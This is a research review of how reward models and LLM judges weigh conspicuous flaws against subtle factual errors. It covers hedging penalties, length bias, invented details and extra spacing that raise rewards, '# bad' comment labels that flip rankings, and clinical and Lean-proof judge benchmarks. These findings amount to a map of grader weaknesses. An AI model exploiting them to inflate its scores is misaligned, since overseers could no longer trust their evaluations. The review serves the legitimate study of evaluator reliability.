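Rewards can also be computed with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The implied reward for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. On four preference datasets, these implied rewards were 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary reward models trained on the same comparisons. Accuracy fell to between 44.6% and 54.4% when the reward was not divided by the original model's probability.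 This may be because the division cancels out how natural a sentence sounds, which is a poor guide to whether it is true.

Scores on the benchmark have risen since 2024, but not for every reward model. The Skywork-Reward-V2 paper reported in 2025 that its strongest models averaged around 90% or more. That same year, Malik and colleagues tested 17 of their own reward models on the benchmark, and the best scored 71.2%.

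### Factual errors and off-topic answers

RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, has one subset for factual errors and another for off-topic answers. Each item contains one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model passes if it gives the good one the highest score. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

For the Factuality subset, the researchers collected ordinary answers from several language models and answers from models told to make subtle mistakes. GPT-4o labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the researchers discarded the sets on which the two models disagreed, roughly 30% of the total. One of the remaining wrong answers describes a nonexistent "bat-smacking bonus" in cricket.

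In the Focus subset, the bad answers respond to a version of the user's question that a language model slightly changed. One user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The bad answers are well written but discuss the bombings' effects on international relations, the environment and public opinion instead.

| Grader | Factuality | Focus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
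| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% | 98.4% | 13.8 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 68.8% | 97.6% | 28.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 73.7% | 93.2% | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.3% | 86.5% | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 (a model judge) | 82.7% | 86.2% | 3.5 |

The top 21 graders in the published ranking all scored higher on Focus than on Factuality, by an average of 16 points. The leading Skywork model failed 15.4% of the Factuality items but only 1.6% of the Focus items.

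These numbers don't prove that reward models underweight subtle errors, because the two subsets use different questions and their flaws are not equally severe. A sensible grader should find off-topic answers easier to reject, since they are useless to the person who asked, while an answer with one false claim may still be mostly helpful. Some of the Factuality labels are also probably wrong, since they depend on two language models agreeing. If a tenth of the items had the wrong answer marked as best, a perfect grader would lose about ten points, which would be more than enough to explain Claude Opus 4's gap but not URM's.

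Better evidence comes from reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves. They used two collections of preference data. Tulu has 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o, and Skywork has 80,000 selected from existing datasets. The table gives Factuality and then Focus accuracy for the best model from each combination.

| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
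| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 74.3 / 71.3 | 62.9 / 93.7 | 73.3 / 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 75.4 / 76.2 | 62.5 / 92.3 | 74.3 / 90.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 69.1 / 76.0 | 60.6 / 83.4 | 74.7 / 81.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | 79.6 / 63.2 | not reported | 80.8 / 77.8 |

Models trained on the Skywork preference data were 23 to 31 points better at rejecting off-topic answers than factual errors. When they were trained on the Tulu data, that advantage was at most 7 points, and it reversed for the largest model, which was 16 points better at rejecting factual errors. The test questions were the same throughout, so differences in difficulty or severity between the subsets can't explain the change. The gap depends heavily on the preference data.

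The comparison is also evidence against lack of knowledge being the main cause in these models. Each of the three smaller starting models scored 8 to 13 points higher on Factuality when trained on the Tulu data than on the Skywork data, so the Skywork-trained versions were not using all the knowledge they had. But the two collections differ in size, subject matter and who labelled them, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the gap.

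Malik and colleagues found that natural errors are harder to catch than induced ones by comparing versions of the Factuality subset in which the wrong answers were all natural, all induced, or a mixture. They give no figures for the difference, but report that models' scores on the versions were highly correlated (above 0.85). Induced errors therefore seem adequate for ranking reward models, but using them probably overstates how well all the models catch errors. One possible explanation is that a model writes something slightly odd when told to make a mistake, whereas its accidental mistakes are what it rates as most plausible. A reward model built on a similar language model might also rate them as plausible.

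The final subset mixes the two kinds of error. Of the six subsets, it best predicted how well a reward model picked among 16 candidate answers on other tasks, so a weakness here is likely to matter in practice.

### When a hedge costs more than an error

The closest published equivalent to comparing a typo with a wrong dosage is comparing a hedge with a wrong answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, on questions with known answers. They phrased some answers directly ("The answer is…") and began others with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…".

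Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for an older model based on DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model.

The next table shows how often each model scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one. The questions are grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), exam questions from 57 subjects (MMLU), general-knowledge questions with plausible wrong options (PlausibleQA), and mixed reasoning tasks (BigBench).

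| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 26.5% | 46.3% | 66.8% | 43.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 47.1% | 55.6% | 62.8% | 46.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 25.4% | 30.9% | 24.4% | 31.7% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 35.1% | 56.8% | 77.7% | 38.6% |
| DeBERTa | 32.0% | 46.0% | 40.1% | 42.3% |

The direct correct answer scores $r(C)$, the hedged correct answer scores $r(C_h)$ and the direct wrong answer scores $r(W)$. The deduction for hedging is $r(C) - r(C_h)$, and the deduction for being wrong is $r(C) - r(W)$. The deduction for hedging is larger exactly when $r(C_h) < r(W)$. A figure below 50% in the table therefore means that the model usually deducted more for the hedge than for the error, which happened in 15 of the 20 cells.

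Hedging a correct answer is, by any reasonable standard, a less serious fault than stating a wrong answer directly. The hedge adds unnecessary doubt, but the wrong answer leaves the reader confident in something false. This result therefore does not depend on a fine judgement about severity.

The penalty for hedging also had little to do with whether doubt was appropriate. Hedging should improve a wrong answer, but on the maths problems, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version only 0.7% of the time. The penalty didn't depend much on whether the model could answer the question, either. Across the four datasets, this model scored the direct version of the correct answer higher on 93% to 100% of the questions it got right, and on 87% to 100% of those it got wrong.

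The test is an imperfect comparison of flaws because the edits differ in size. The hedge adds several words to a very short answer, while the error may change only one. Reward models may also have learned to penalise doubt because raters like confidence, in which case we could infer little from the test about how they treat typos or broken formatting.

### Length can count for or against an answer

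Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models still prefer longer answers. They collected a correct and an incorrect solution to each maths problem in a set. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then had a language model expand the correct solutions to about 477 words. The first two columns of figures show how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

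| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model, from 2023, could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, and seemed to do so only when the correct solution was longer. The four newer models, by contrast, were fairly good at detecting errors in short solutions but much worse when the correct solution was padded. This is probably because their developers selected training data to remove the old preference for length and overcorrected.

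In 44% of these comparisons, the AllenAI model scored the answer with the wrong result higher than the correct but padded one. Some deduction for padding is fair, but 300 extra words of correct explanation are less harmful than a wrong result.

The reversal also makes the 2024 RM-Bench results a poor guide to newer models. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the wrong answer is written in a more elaborate style than the right one. If newer models penalize padding more generally, they should make fewer errors on these comparisons and more errors when the wrong answer is short.

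### Subtracting a bias from the score

Fein and colleagues corrected some of these biases without retraining. A reward model represents the text as a long list of numbers, the vector $\mathbf{h}$, just before it calculates the score. The researchers averaged this vector over examples with a feature, such as hedging, and over matching examples without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents the feature. They then removed that direction from every answer:

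$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction, which was 1 in these tests. If the score is a weighted sum $r = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$, the corrected score is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p})$$

The correction thus subtracts how strongly the feature is present in the answer, multiplied by how much the score responds to it.

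The correction for hedging reduced the average loss of accuracy from hedging a correct answer from 22.6 points to about zero. The correction for length narrowed the gap between short and long solutions in all five models, although the improvement for the Llama-based Skywork model was too small to be statistically significant. Applying all the corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

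But removing the length bias did not make the models better at finding errors. On short solutions, the accuracy of the four newer models changed by less than one point, and DeBERTa, which could no longer rely on length, performed no better than chance on long solutions as well. The correction keeps length from obscuring whatever the model can detect, but it can't add knowledge missing from the original score.

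The method also failed on sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. The researchers kept only questions on which the reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. With the suggestion added, the models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. They had ranked the same answers correctly without it, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the errors. Subtracting a direction for agreement reduced the errors only with harmful side effects, such as making the models less likely to favour answers that agreed with users who were right.

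Reward models also weakly prefer the writing style of particular language models, a bias that Fein and colleagues expect to resist such corrections. They measured how typical each answer was of one model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. A reward gap may therefore partly reflect the style of the language model that inserted the error.

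### Invented details and extra spaces

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used language models to search for biases in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model that scored 98.4% on Focus, without starting from a list of suspected ones. One language model read sample answers with their rewards and suggested features that might raise the score. Others rewrote answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. The search kept features that raised the reward even though the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred answers without them, and then tried variations of those features.

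The table includes two results for flaws that lowered the reward, which came up during the search for other features. The last column shows how often the judge preferred the version with the flaw.

| Flaw added | Subject of the prompts | Average change in reward | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific invented details | Events that never happened | +2.52 | 16% |
| Extra spacing between words | Opinions on politics | +0.91 | 22% |
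| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | +0.41 | 3% |
| Minor typing errors | Opinions on politics | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | Opinions on politics | −0.76 | 0% |

When a user asks about an event that never happened, a good answer points this out. Adding plausible false details makes the answer much worse, but it raised the reward model's score by 2.52 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a 93% chance of the fabricated version being preferred. The same model gave lower scores for typing errors, which do far less harm.

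These figures are only suggestive. The typing errors and the fabrications appeared in answers to different kinds of prompts, and a typing error in an answer about a fictitious event might lower the score by a different amount. The results for typing errors, repeated words and spacing in the table also come from small batches used during the search, in which a single language model did the rewriting. Because the search targets bad features that the reward model rewards, it can't show how often the model scores fabrications correctly.

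The spacing results don't fit the idea that reward models punish whatever people find conspicuous. Three spaces between every pair of words is hard to miss, and the judge strongly disliked it, yet the reward went up. Wang and colleagues found the same effect on most, but not all, of the conversational topics they tried. Perhaps raters saw too little text like this in the training data for the model to learn that people dislike it.

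### Edits that should make no difference

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters pairs of answers from the first RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Most edits apply equally to both answers. The results below are for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of the seven scalar reward models the paper tests.

| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
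|---|---|---|
| Put spaces around punctuation | 91.6% | 90.9% |
| Swap neighbouring letters in half the words | 90.5% | 84.2% |
| Paraphrase the prompt and both answers | 90.5% | 75.0% |
| Exchange the answer formats in maths | 95.3% | 72.7% |
| Add "# bad" to every line of both programs | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Add "# bad" to the correct program, "# good" to the wrong one | 92.7% | 22.0% |

The comments in the last two rows don't affect what the programs do. Marking both programs as bad changed nothing, but marking only the correct one as bad reversed most of the rankings, and six of the seven scalar models fell below 50%. The obvious label affected the scores more than an error that takes some checking to find.

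The maths result has a similar cause. In the original benchmark, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped these formats, rewards fell for correct solutions and rose for wrong ones. Some of the reward models' accuracy in maths therefore came from recognising the format.

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more than scrambling letters in half the words did for five of the seven models. That is surprising if reward models mainly react to visible damage. But a language model wrote the paraphrases, and some may have shifted the meaning slightly. The scrambling also damaged both answers, so their penalties may largely have cancelled out. The benchmark measures how easily such changes make a model rank answers wrongly, not how much a typing error lowers an answer's score when only that answer has it.

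These models date from 2024. Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, which cut the loss of accuracy on difficult chat questions from 16.6 points to 8.7.

Accuracy changes only when the order of two answers flips, so it misses smaller shifts. *Reward Auditor* tests for these by converting each pair's reward gap into the probability that the better answer wins, before and after an edit. If an edit lowers that probability from 95% to 55%, the ranking is still right, but most of the margin is gone. The effect size is the average drop across all pairs divided by the standard deviation of the drops. To check whether the drop could be due to chance, the method repeatedly flips the signs of the individual drops at random and counts how often the average is at least as large. A reward model fails only if the drop is statistically significant and larger than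 a limit chosen in advance. The method also adjusts for running ten tests at once, because otherwise a model would probably fail some by chance.

The same paired test could compare conspicuous and subtle flaws, but researchers should apply it to the reward gaps rather than the winning probabilities, because probabilities flatten out near 100%. A typo that lowers the better answer's reward by 3 points would lower its winning probability by 45 percentage points if it started 3 points ahead, but by only 4.5 if it started 6 points ahead.

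### The comparison still missing

None of these studies asked people to rate how noticeable and how harmful each flaw was and then compared the reward gaps for equally harmful flaws, so the evidence is indirect. The hedging results are the most convincing because they compare both flaws on the same questions, and there is little doubt about which flaw is worse. In them, several leading reward models often deduct more for a visible, mostly harmless phrase than for a wrong answer. The "# bad" comment results also suggest this, but they come from older models and an edit designed to mislead.

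The evidence gives much less support to a general rule that more visible flaws lower the reward more. Triple spaces raised the reward, and padding raised it in the oldest model that Fein and colleagues tested but lowered it in the newer ones. Scalar reward models are better described as responding strongly to visible features, in directions that depend on their training, and these responses can outweigh a factual error.

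A direct test could start with the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, some of which share a starting model but differ in preference data. Switching between the Tulu and Skywork data changed the balance between Factuality and Focus by 16 to 34 points, depending on the starting model. Researchers could use the Tulu and Skywork versions of the same model to score matched pairs, such as a garbled temperature and a wrong one in the same recipe. The scores would show whether the imbalance remains when the flaws are equally severe, and whether the preference data controls it.

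## Testing language models used as judges and step-by-step graders

The closest published comparison of factual errors with visible flaws tested people and model judges, not scalar reward models. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, in six ways. One answer was correct. Three contained factual errors, with one minor error in the first, about three minor errors in the second, and about three major errors in the third. The other two had no factual errors but imitated learners of English, one with spelling mistakes and the other with grammatical mistakes. GPT-4 wrote two versions of each answer, one of about 100 words and one of about 50, and the researchers edited any that lacked the intended mistakes.

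GPT-4 and a second model, Claude-1, compared every pair of the 12 answers to each question in both orders, which makes 5,280 comparisons. A group of 377 crowdworkers judged the same pairs, and 20 "expert annotators", people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use to rank players. If two answers have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of wins for A is

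$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. All the answers in the table except the last are about 100 words long.

| Answer | Crowdworkers | Expert annotators | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
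| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

Both models rated answers with several major factual errors above answers with bad grammar. The ratings imply that GPT-4 would choose the false answer 63% of the time and Claude-1 61%. The expert annotators would choose the ungrammatical but true answer 78% of the time, while the crowdworkers barely distinguished the two. The paper's best-known finding, that judges prefer factual errors to bad grammar, therefore applies to the two models but not to the more careful human annotators. Even GPT-4, however, rated misspelled answers 352 points above those with major factual errors.

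The major errors were also obvious. The example answer about stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day and an invented practice called "Floga", which combines flute-playing with yoga. The ungrammatical answer has a mistake in nearly every clause, but its advice is sound. GPT-4 probably detected both kinds of flaw and penalized the grammar more.

A follow-up supports this reading. When Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 to judge accuracy and language separately, the ungrammatical answers scored 1018 for accuracy and 560 for language, while those with major factual errors scored 794 and 995. GPT-4 could detect the false answers, but language dominated its overall verdict. Bad grammar also lowered its accuracy scores. The ungrammatical answers contained no factual errors, yet they scored lower on accuracy than answers with one minor factual error, which got 1120.

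The study has clear weaknesses. GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers. At least one kind of answer appeared in only 28 of the experts' comparisons, and the experts agreed with the crowdworkers barely more often than chance. Nobody matched the flaws for severity or counted the mistakes in each answer, so an answer with broken grammar throughout may have had more wrong with it than one with three false claims.

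### What goes into an overall verdict

If a judge can recognise a false answer and still prefer it, how it weighs different qualities matters as much as its ability to detect errors. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) studied this weighting in Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4. Four judges each gave an overall preference and separate ones for style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. The average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

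The near-perfect correlation for style is weaker evidence than it looks. The same judge produced all of the ratings, so its general opinion of an answer may have influenced them all. Correctness also correlated strongly, and better models tend to be better at several things.

The researchers' second experiment is more informative. They changed all of one model's answers in the same way and measured how much the model's benchmark score fell.

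| Change to every answer | Score lost |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

To make a fact wrong, the team might change a claim that something always holds to a claim that it never does. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, penalised this far less than sarcasm, which is unpleasant but leaves the information intact. However, the edits differ in size, since the sarcasm runs through the whole answer and the error may occupy one word. Compression may also have removed useful explanation, although the instructions said to keep every factual claim. Bland wording ran through the whole answer too, but was penalised less than the wrong fact. GPT-4o-mini therefore penalised some visible stylistic flaws heavily and largely ignored others.

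### Why misspellings often cost nothing

The FBI benchmark's results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that judges penalize conspicuous flaws more. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, had GPT-4-Turbo answer 500 prompts and then plant flaws of 22 kinds in the answers. Graduate students checked each altered answer. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 are flawed and 516 have harmless edits, many of them paraphrases.

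The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo failed to lower its score for the flawed answer when it graded answers one at a time, with a plain prompt that asked for an explanation and a score.

| Flaw | Type of task | Score not lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent text | Long-form writing | 10% |
| Number miscopied from the question | Reasoning | 14% |
| Wrong units | Reasoning | 21% |
| Wrong formula | Reasoning | 22% |
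| Wrong calculation | Reasoning | 23% |
| Doing more than the user asked | Instructions | 38% |
| Doing less than the user asked | Instructions | 43% |
| Wrong final answer after correct working | Reasoning | 44% |
| Fact replaced with its opposite | Factual | 46% |
| Fact replaced with a related falsehood | Factual | 51% |
| Wrong name | Factual | 51% |
| False statement added | Factual | 56% |
| Grammatical mistakes | Long-form writing | 57% |
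| Inconsistent tone or terms | Long-form writing | 58% |
| Required format ignored | Instructions | 58% |
| Wrong number in a fact | Factual | 59% |
| Steps out of the requested order | Instructions | 59% |
| Important fact removed | Factual | 64% |
| Vague or irrelevant text | Long-form writing | 67% |
| Events or ideas out of order | Long-form writing | 75% |
| Misspellings | Long-form writing | 80% |
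| False assumption about the request | Instructions | 85% |

By type of task, 57% of the flaws in long-form writing and 57% of the failures to follow instructions went unpunished, as did 54% of the factual flaws and 25% of the reasoning flaws. The results for incoherent text fit the idea that judges punish conspicuous flaws, but the results for misspellings don't. Most people would spot "tocixity" sooner than a slip in arithmetic, yet GPT-4-Turbo failed to penalize misspellings more than three times as often as wrong calculations.

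Part of this is sensible grading. A few misspellings do little harm to a long answer, so a judge that gives whole-number scores may reasonably leave the score unchanged, while a wrong calculation can make a maths answer useless. The judge can also check a calculation by redoing it, whereas checking a fact depends on remembering it. A flaw that stands out to people may not stand out to a language model, which can usually work out what a misspelled word means. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of research on language models as judges in medicine, also reports that they did badly at assessing grammar in clinical summaries and at finding invented content.

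Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare two answers side by side, the same format Wu and Aji used with GPT-4. When asked for a verdict without an explanation, it failed to choose the original over the misspelled copy 88% of the time, usually because it called both answers equally good. It failed 41% of the time when facts had been replaced with related falsehoods. The side-by-side format alone therefore does not explain why GPT-4 judged grammar so severely in Wu and Aji's study. A likelier reason is that Wu and Aji's imitation learners made mistakes throughout their answers, although the two studies also used different versions of GPT-4.

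GPT-4-Turbo also changed its score for 29% of the harmless edits. If all those changes were deductions, harmless edits lowered the score more often than misspellings did (20%), so there is no evidence that the judge reacted to the misspellings. The comparison is rough because a paraphrase changes far more of the text than a misspelling does.

False alarms also change the verdict on rubrics. Doddapaneni and colleagues concluded that plain prompts worked better for scoring single answers, because adding a written rubric raised the share of unpunished factual errors from 54% to 73%. But the rubric also cut the share of harmless edits that changed the score from 29% to 4%. Treating those changes as false alarms gives

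$$d'_{\text{plain}} = z(0.46) - z(0.29) \approx 0.45, \qquad d'_{\text{rubric}} = z(0.27) - z(0.04) \approx 1.14$$

The same calculation gives an increase from 0.38 to 0.71 for long-form writing and from 1.2 to 2.2 for reasoning. The judge with the rubric was better at separating flawed answers from harmless edits but more lenient overall, perhaps because its scale had only three points.

### Planted faults in clinical records

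These judges all date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Research in 2026 also moved to harder material, such as the work of agents that operate other software.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) adapted the paired design of *trajectory-judge* to agents that look up test results and order treatment in a simulated electronic health record system. Ghafouri started with 193 runs that had passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker, and made 416 faulty runs by planting one fault in each. Six open-weight judges read each run separately. The next table shows paired discrimination, averaged over the judges.

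| What the judge sees | Faults that leave the final answer unchanged | Faults that change it | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| + the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| + the data the record system returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| + the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer flagged more than half of the clean runs and could not detect faults of either kind. They missed even the faults that changed the answer, because they had nothing to compare it with. Once the judges saw the patient's data, they detected most faults and raised few false alarms.

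The faults still differed a great deal in how often the judges caught them, even with everything in view.

| Planted fault | Faulty runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 99% |
| Wrong patient | 98% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 95% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 95% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 93% |
| Order reported as done but never placed | 80% |
| Decision that contradicts a laboratory result | 78% |
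| Clinical value misreported | 49% |

The figure for skipped laboratory checks is misleading. Paired discrimination for that fault was at most 0.74, so the judges must also have flagged at least a fifth of the matching clean runs. Paired discrimination was between 0.83 and 0.93 for wrong patients, units, doses and codes.

Misreported values are the closest of these faults to a subtle factual error. The agent reports a number that looks normal but contradicts the record. The judges had the correct number but still missed the fault about half the time. Of the faults that could cause at least temporary harm requiring treatment, 18 were missed by a majority of the judges, and all 18 were misreported values. Ghafouri assigned these levels of harm by rule, and no clinician reviewed them.

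Showing judges the agent's reasoning reduced their paired discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. The false-alarm rate barely changed, which suggests that the judges became less sensitive to the errors. They may have trusted a number more when the agent's reasoning repeated it. In Cai and colleagues' study of image questions, plausible explanations also made judges accept more wrong answers, but those judges became more lenient with right answers too.

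MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. MedGemma also did worse overall than Gemma 3, its general-purpose counterpart. Medical training evidently doesn't guarantee that a judge will catch dangerous errors, although nine overdoses is a small sample.

### Noticing an error without penalising it

Some judges describe an error in their explanations but still give a favourable verdict. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for verdicts of "safe", and nine of them stated that a reported value contradicted the record. In Wu and Aji's study, GPT-4 sometimes preferred a longer answer with major factual errors to a short correct one, even after pointing out the errors.

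Doddapaneni and colleagues looked for this behaviour more systematically. They took the cases in which a flawed answer got the same score as the original and had GPT-3.5-Turbo check whether the judge's explanation mentioned a mistake. Some explanations did, but counting them as detections improved the results only slightly. The judge's explanation therefore never mentioned most of the unpunished flaws in the FBI benchmark.

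A written explanation can help show whether a judge missed an error or detected it but gave it little weight. A scalar reward model's score doesn't distinguish these cases, since the deduction can be equally small in both.

### Information that isn't there

A judge can also fail to detect that something is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this with notes of consultations between doctors and patients. AI software now drafts many such notes, and human audits of its drafts have found that omissions make up more than half of all errors. The researchers corrected reference notes, many of them written by clinicians, against transcripts of the consultations. They then made copies of the corrected notes, each with one fact removed, added or altered. They tested eight judge designs, three of which appear below. The middle columns show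 how often the judge scored the flawed note below the corrected note, with ties counting as half, so 50% is chance.

| Judge's instructions and output | Added or altered fact | Removed fact | Notes with a removed fact flagged | Original notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the transcript supports the note; yes or no | 87.5% | 50.0% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Also check for missing information; yes or no | 79.2% | 53.9% | 40.3% | 31.8% |
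| Also check for missing information; average of eight scores | 93.9% | 63.4% | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The first judge was not told to look for omissions, so its failure is unsurprising. Telling the judge to look for them made it flag four times as many notes with a removed fact, but it also flagged nearly a third of the original notes, so it had mostly become stricter. Even the best design ranked fewer than two thirds of the omission pairs correctly.

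The best design scored higher on omissions that the researchers' rubric classed as critical (68%) than on peripheral ones (57%). The judge did worst, at 53%, when the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, as when a finding is missing from the examination notes but remains in the doctor's conclusions. Some of these partial omissions may do little harm, because a reader can still find the fact.

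Fox and colleagues, who run judges of this kind in production, tested all eight designs without extended reasoning and with limited output length. Judges that reason for longer might find more errors. But the imbalance appeared again in two designs built on a Gemini model, which scored 95% and 96% on added or altered facts and 55% and 68% on omissions. People may not have the same imbalance. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, cited by Fox and colleagues, doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors.

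LLM judges have trouble counting omissions in radiology reports even when they are given the original text. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026), the researchers planted one, two or three errors in each report and had judges count them by comparing the altered report with the original. The judges found most of the invented findings but undercounted the missing ones whenever there was more than one. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the rank correlation between the planted and reported number of errors was 0.87 to 0.91 for invented findings and 0.74 to 0.75 for missing ones, depending on the prompt.

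The imbalance may partly come from the test. If two neighbouring findings are both missing, a judge could reasonably count them as one omission. On another set of reports, where the errors occurred naturally, the judges' counts agreed with radiologists' counts about equally well for invented and missing findings.

Rubrics can create the opposite blind spot. A medical rubric typically lists points that a good answer should include and some that it should not, and the judge checks the answer against each one. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted errors in medical answers without looking at the rubrics and found that the scores often did not change. In one example, multiplying a dose by 100 left the score practically the same. In 80% of their reviews, clinicians judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

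Rubrics worked best when a criterion stated the relevant fact. On a set of hard medical falsehoods, detailed rubrics favoured the correct answer 79.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Removing the criteria that check facts reduced this to 66.2% and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%. Without those criteria, the judge had no basis for telling many of the answers apart, but it did not come to prefer the false ones, which won outright about 14% of the time instead of 19%. How well a rubric catches an error therefore depends much more on whether its writer anticipated the error than on how obvious the error would be to a doctor.

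### Equally fatal flaws in formal proofs

In formal mathematics, conspicuous and subtle flaws can be nearly equal in severity. Lean 4 is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) pairs correct Lean proofs of competition problems with five kinds of wrong answer, with 50 pairs for each kind. None of the wrong answers is a valid proof, so all five kinds fail the task equally.

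The most conspicuous flaw is an answer in Python instead of Lean. The others are a single small change to a correct proof, a wrong proof with comments that defend it, a mistake that theorem-proving models often make, and a long proof that looks sophisticated but fails. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and passed only if it chose the correct proof both times, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

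| Judge | Python | Small change | Defended with comments | Typical mistake | Long and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-14B | 100% | 28% | 34% | 12% | 2% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 96% | 16% | 40% | 8% | 0% |
| Selene-1-70B | 96% | 44% | 44% | 18% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 94% | 32% | 44% | 14% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 46% | 52% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 26% | 40% | 46% | 36% |

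The first three models, which have special training in judging answers, nearly always rejected the Python code but nearly always failed on the long wrong proofs. Because the two flaws are equally severe, this is some of the clearest evidence that certain graders punish conspicuous flaws more reliably than subtle ones.

Many of CompassJudger's failures were consistent preferences for the wrong proof, not indecision. It gave the same verdict in both orders for 190 of the 250 pairs. Subtracting its correct verdicts leaves 102 pairs in which it preferred the wrong proof both times. None of these involved Python, and they make up about half of the 200 pairs with a subtler flaw.

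Ulusan and colleagues suggest that training on preferences teaches judges to recognise surface features without teaching them to follow a proof. But Qwen2.5-Coder, which was not trained as a judge, shows almost the same pattern. Limited ability to check proofs seems a simpler explanation for the pattern in both.

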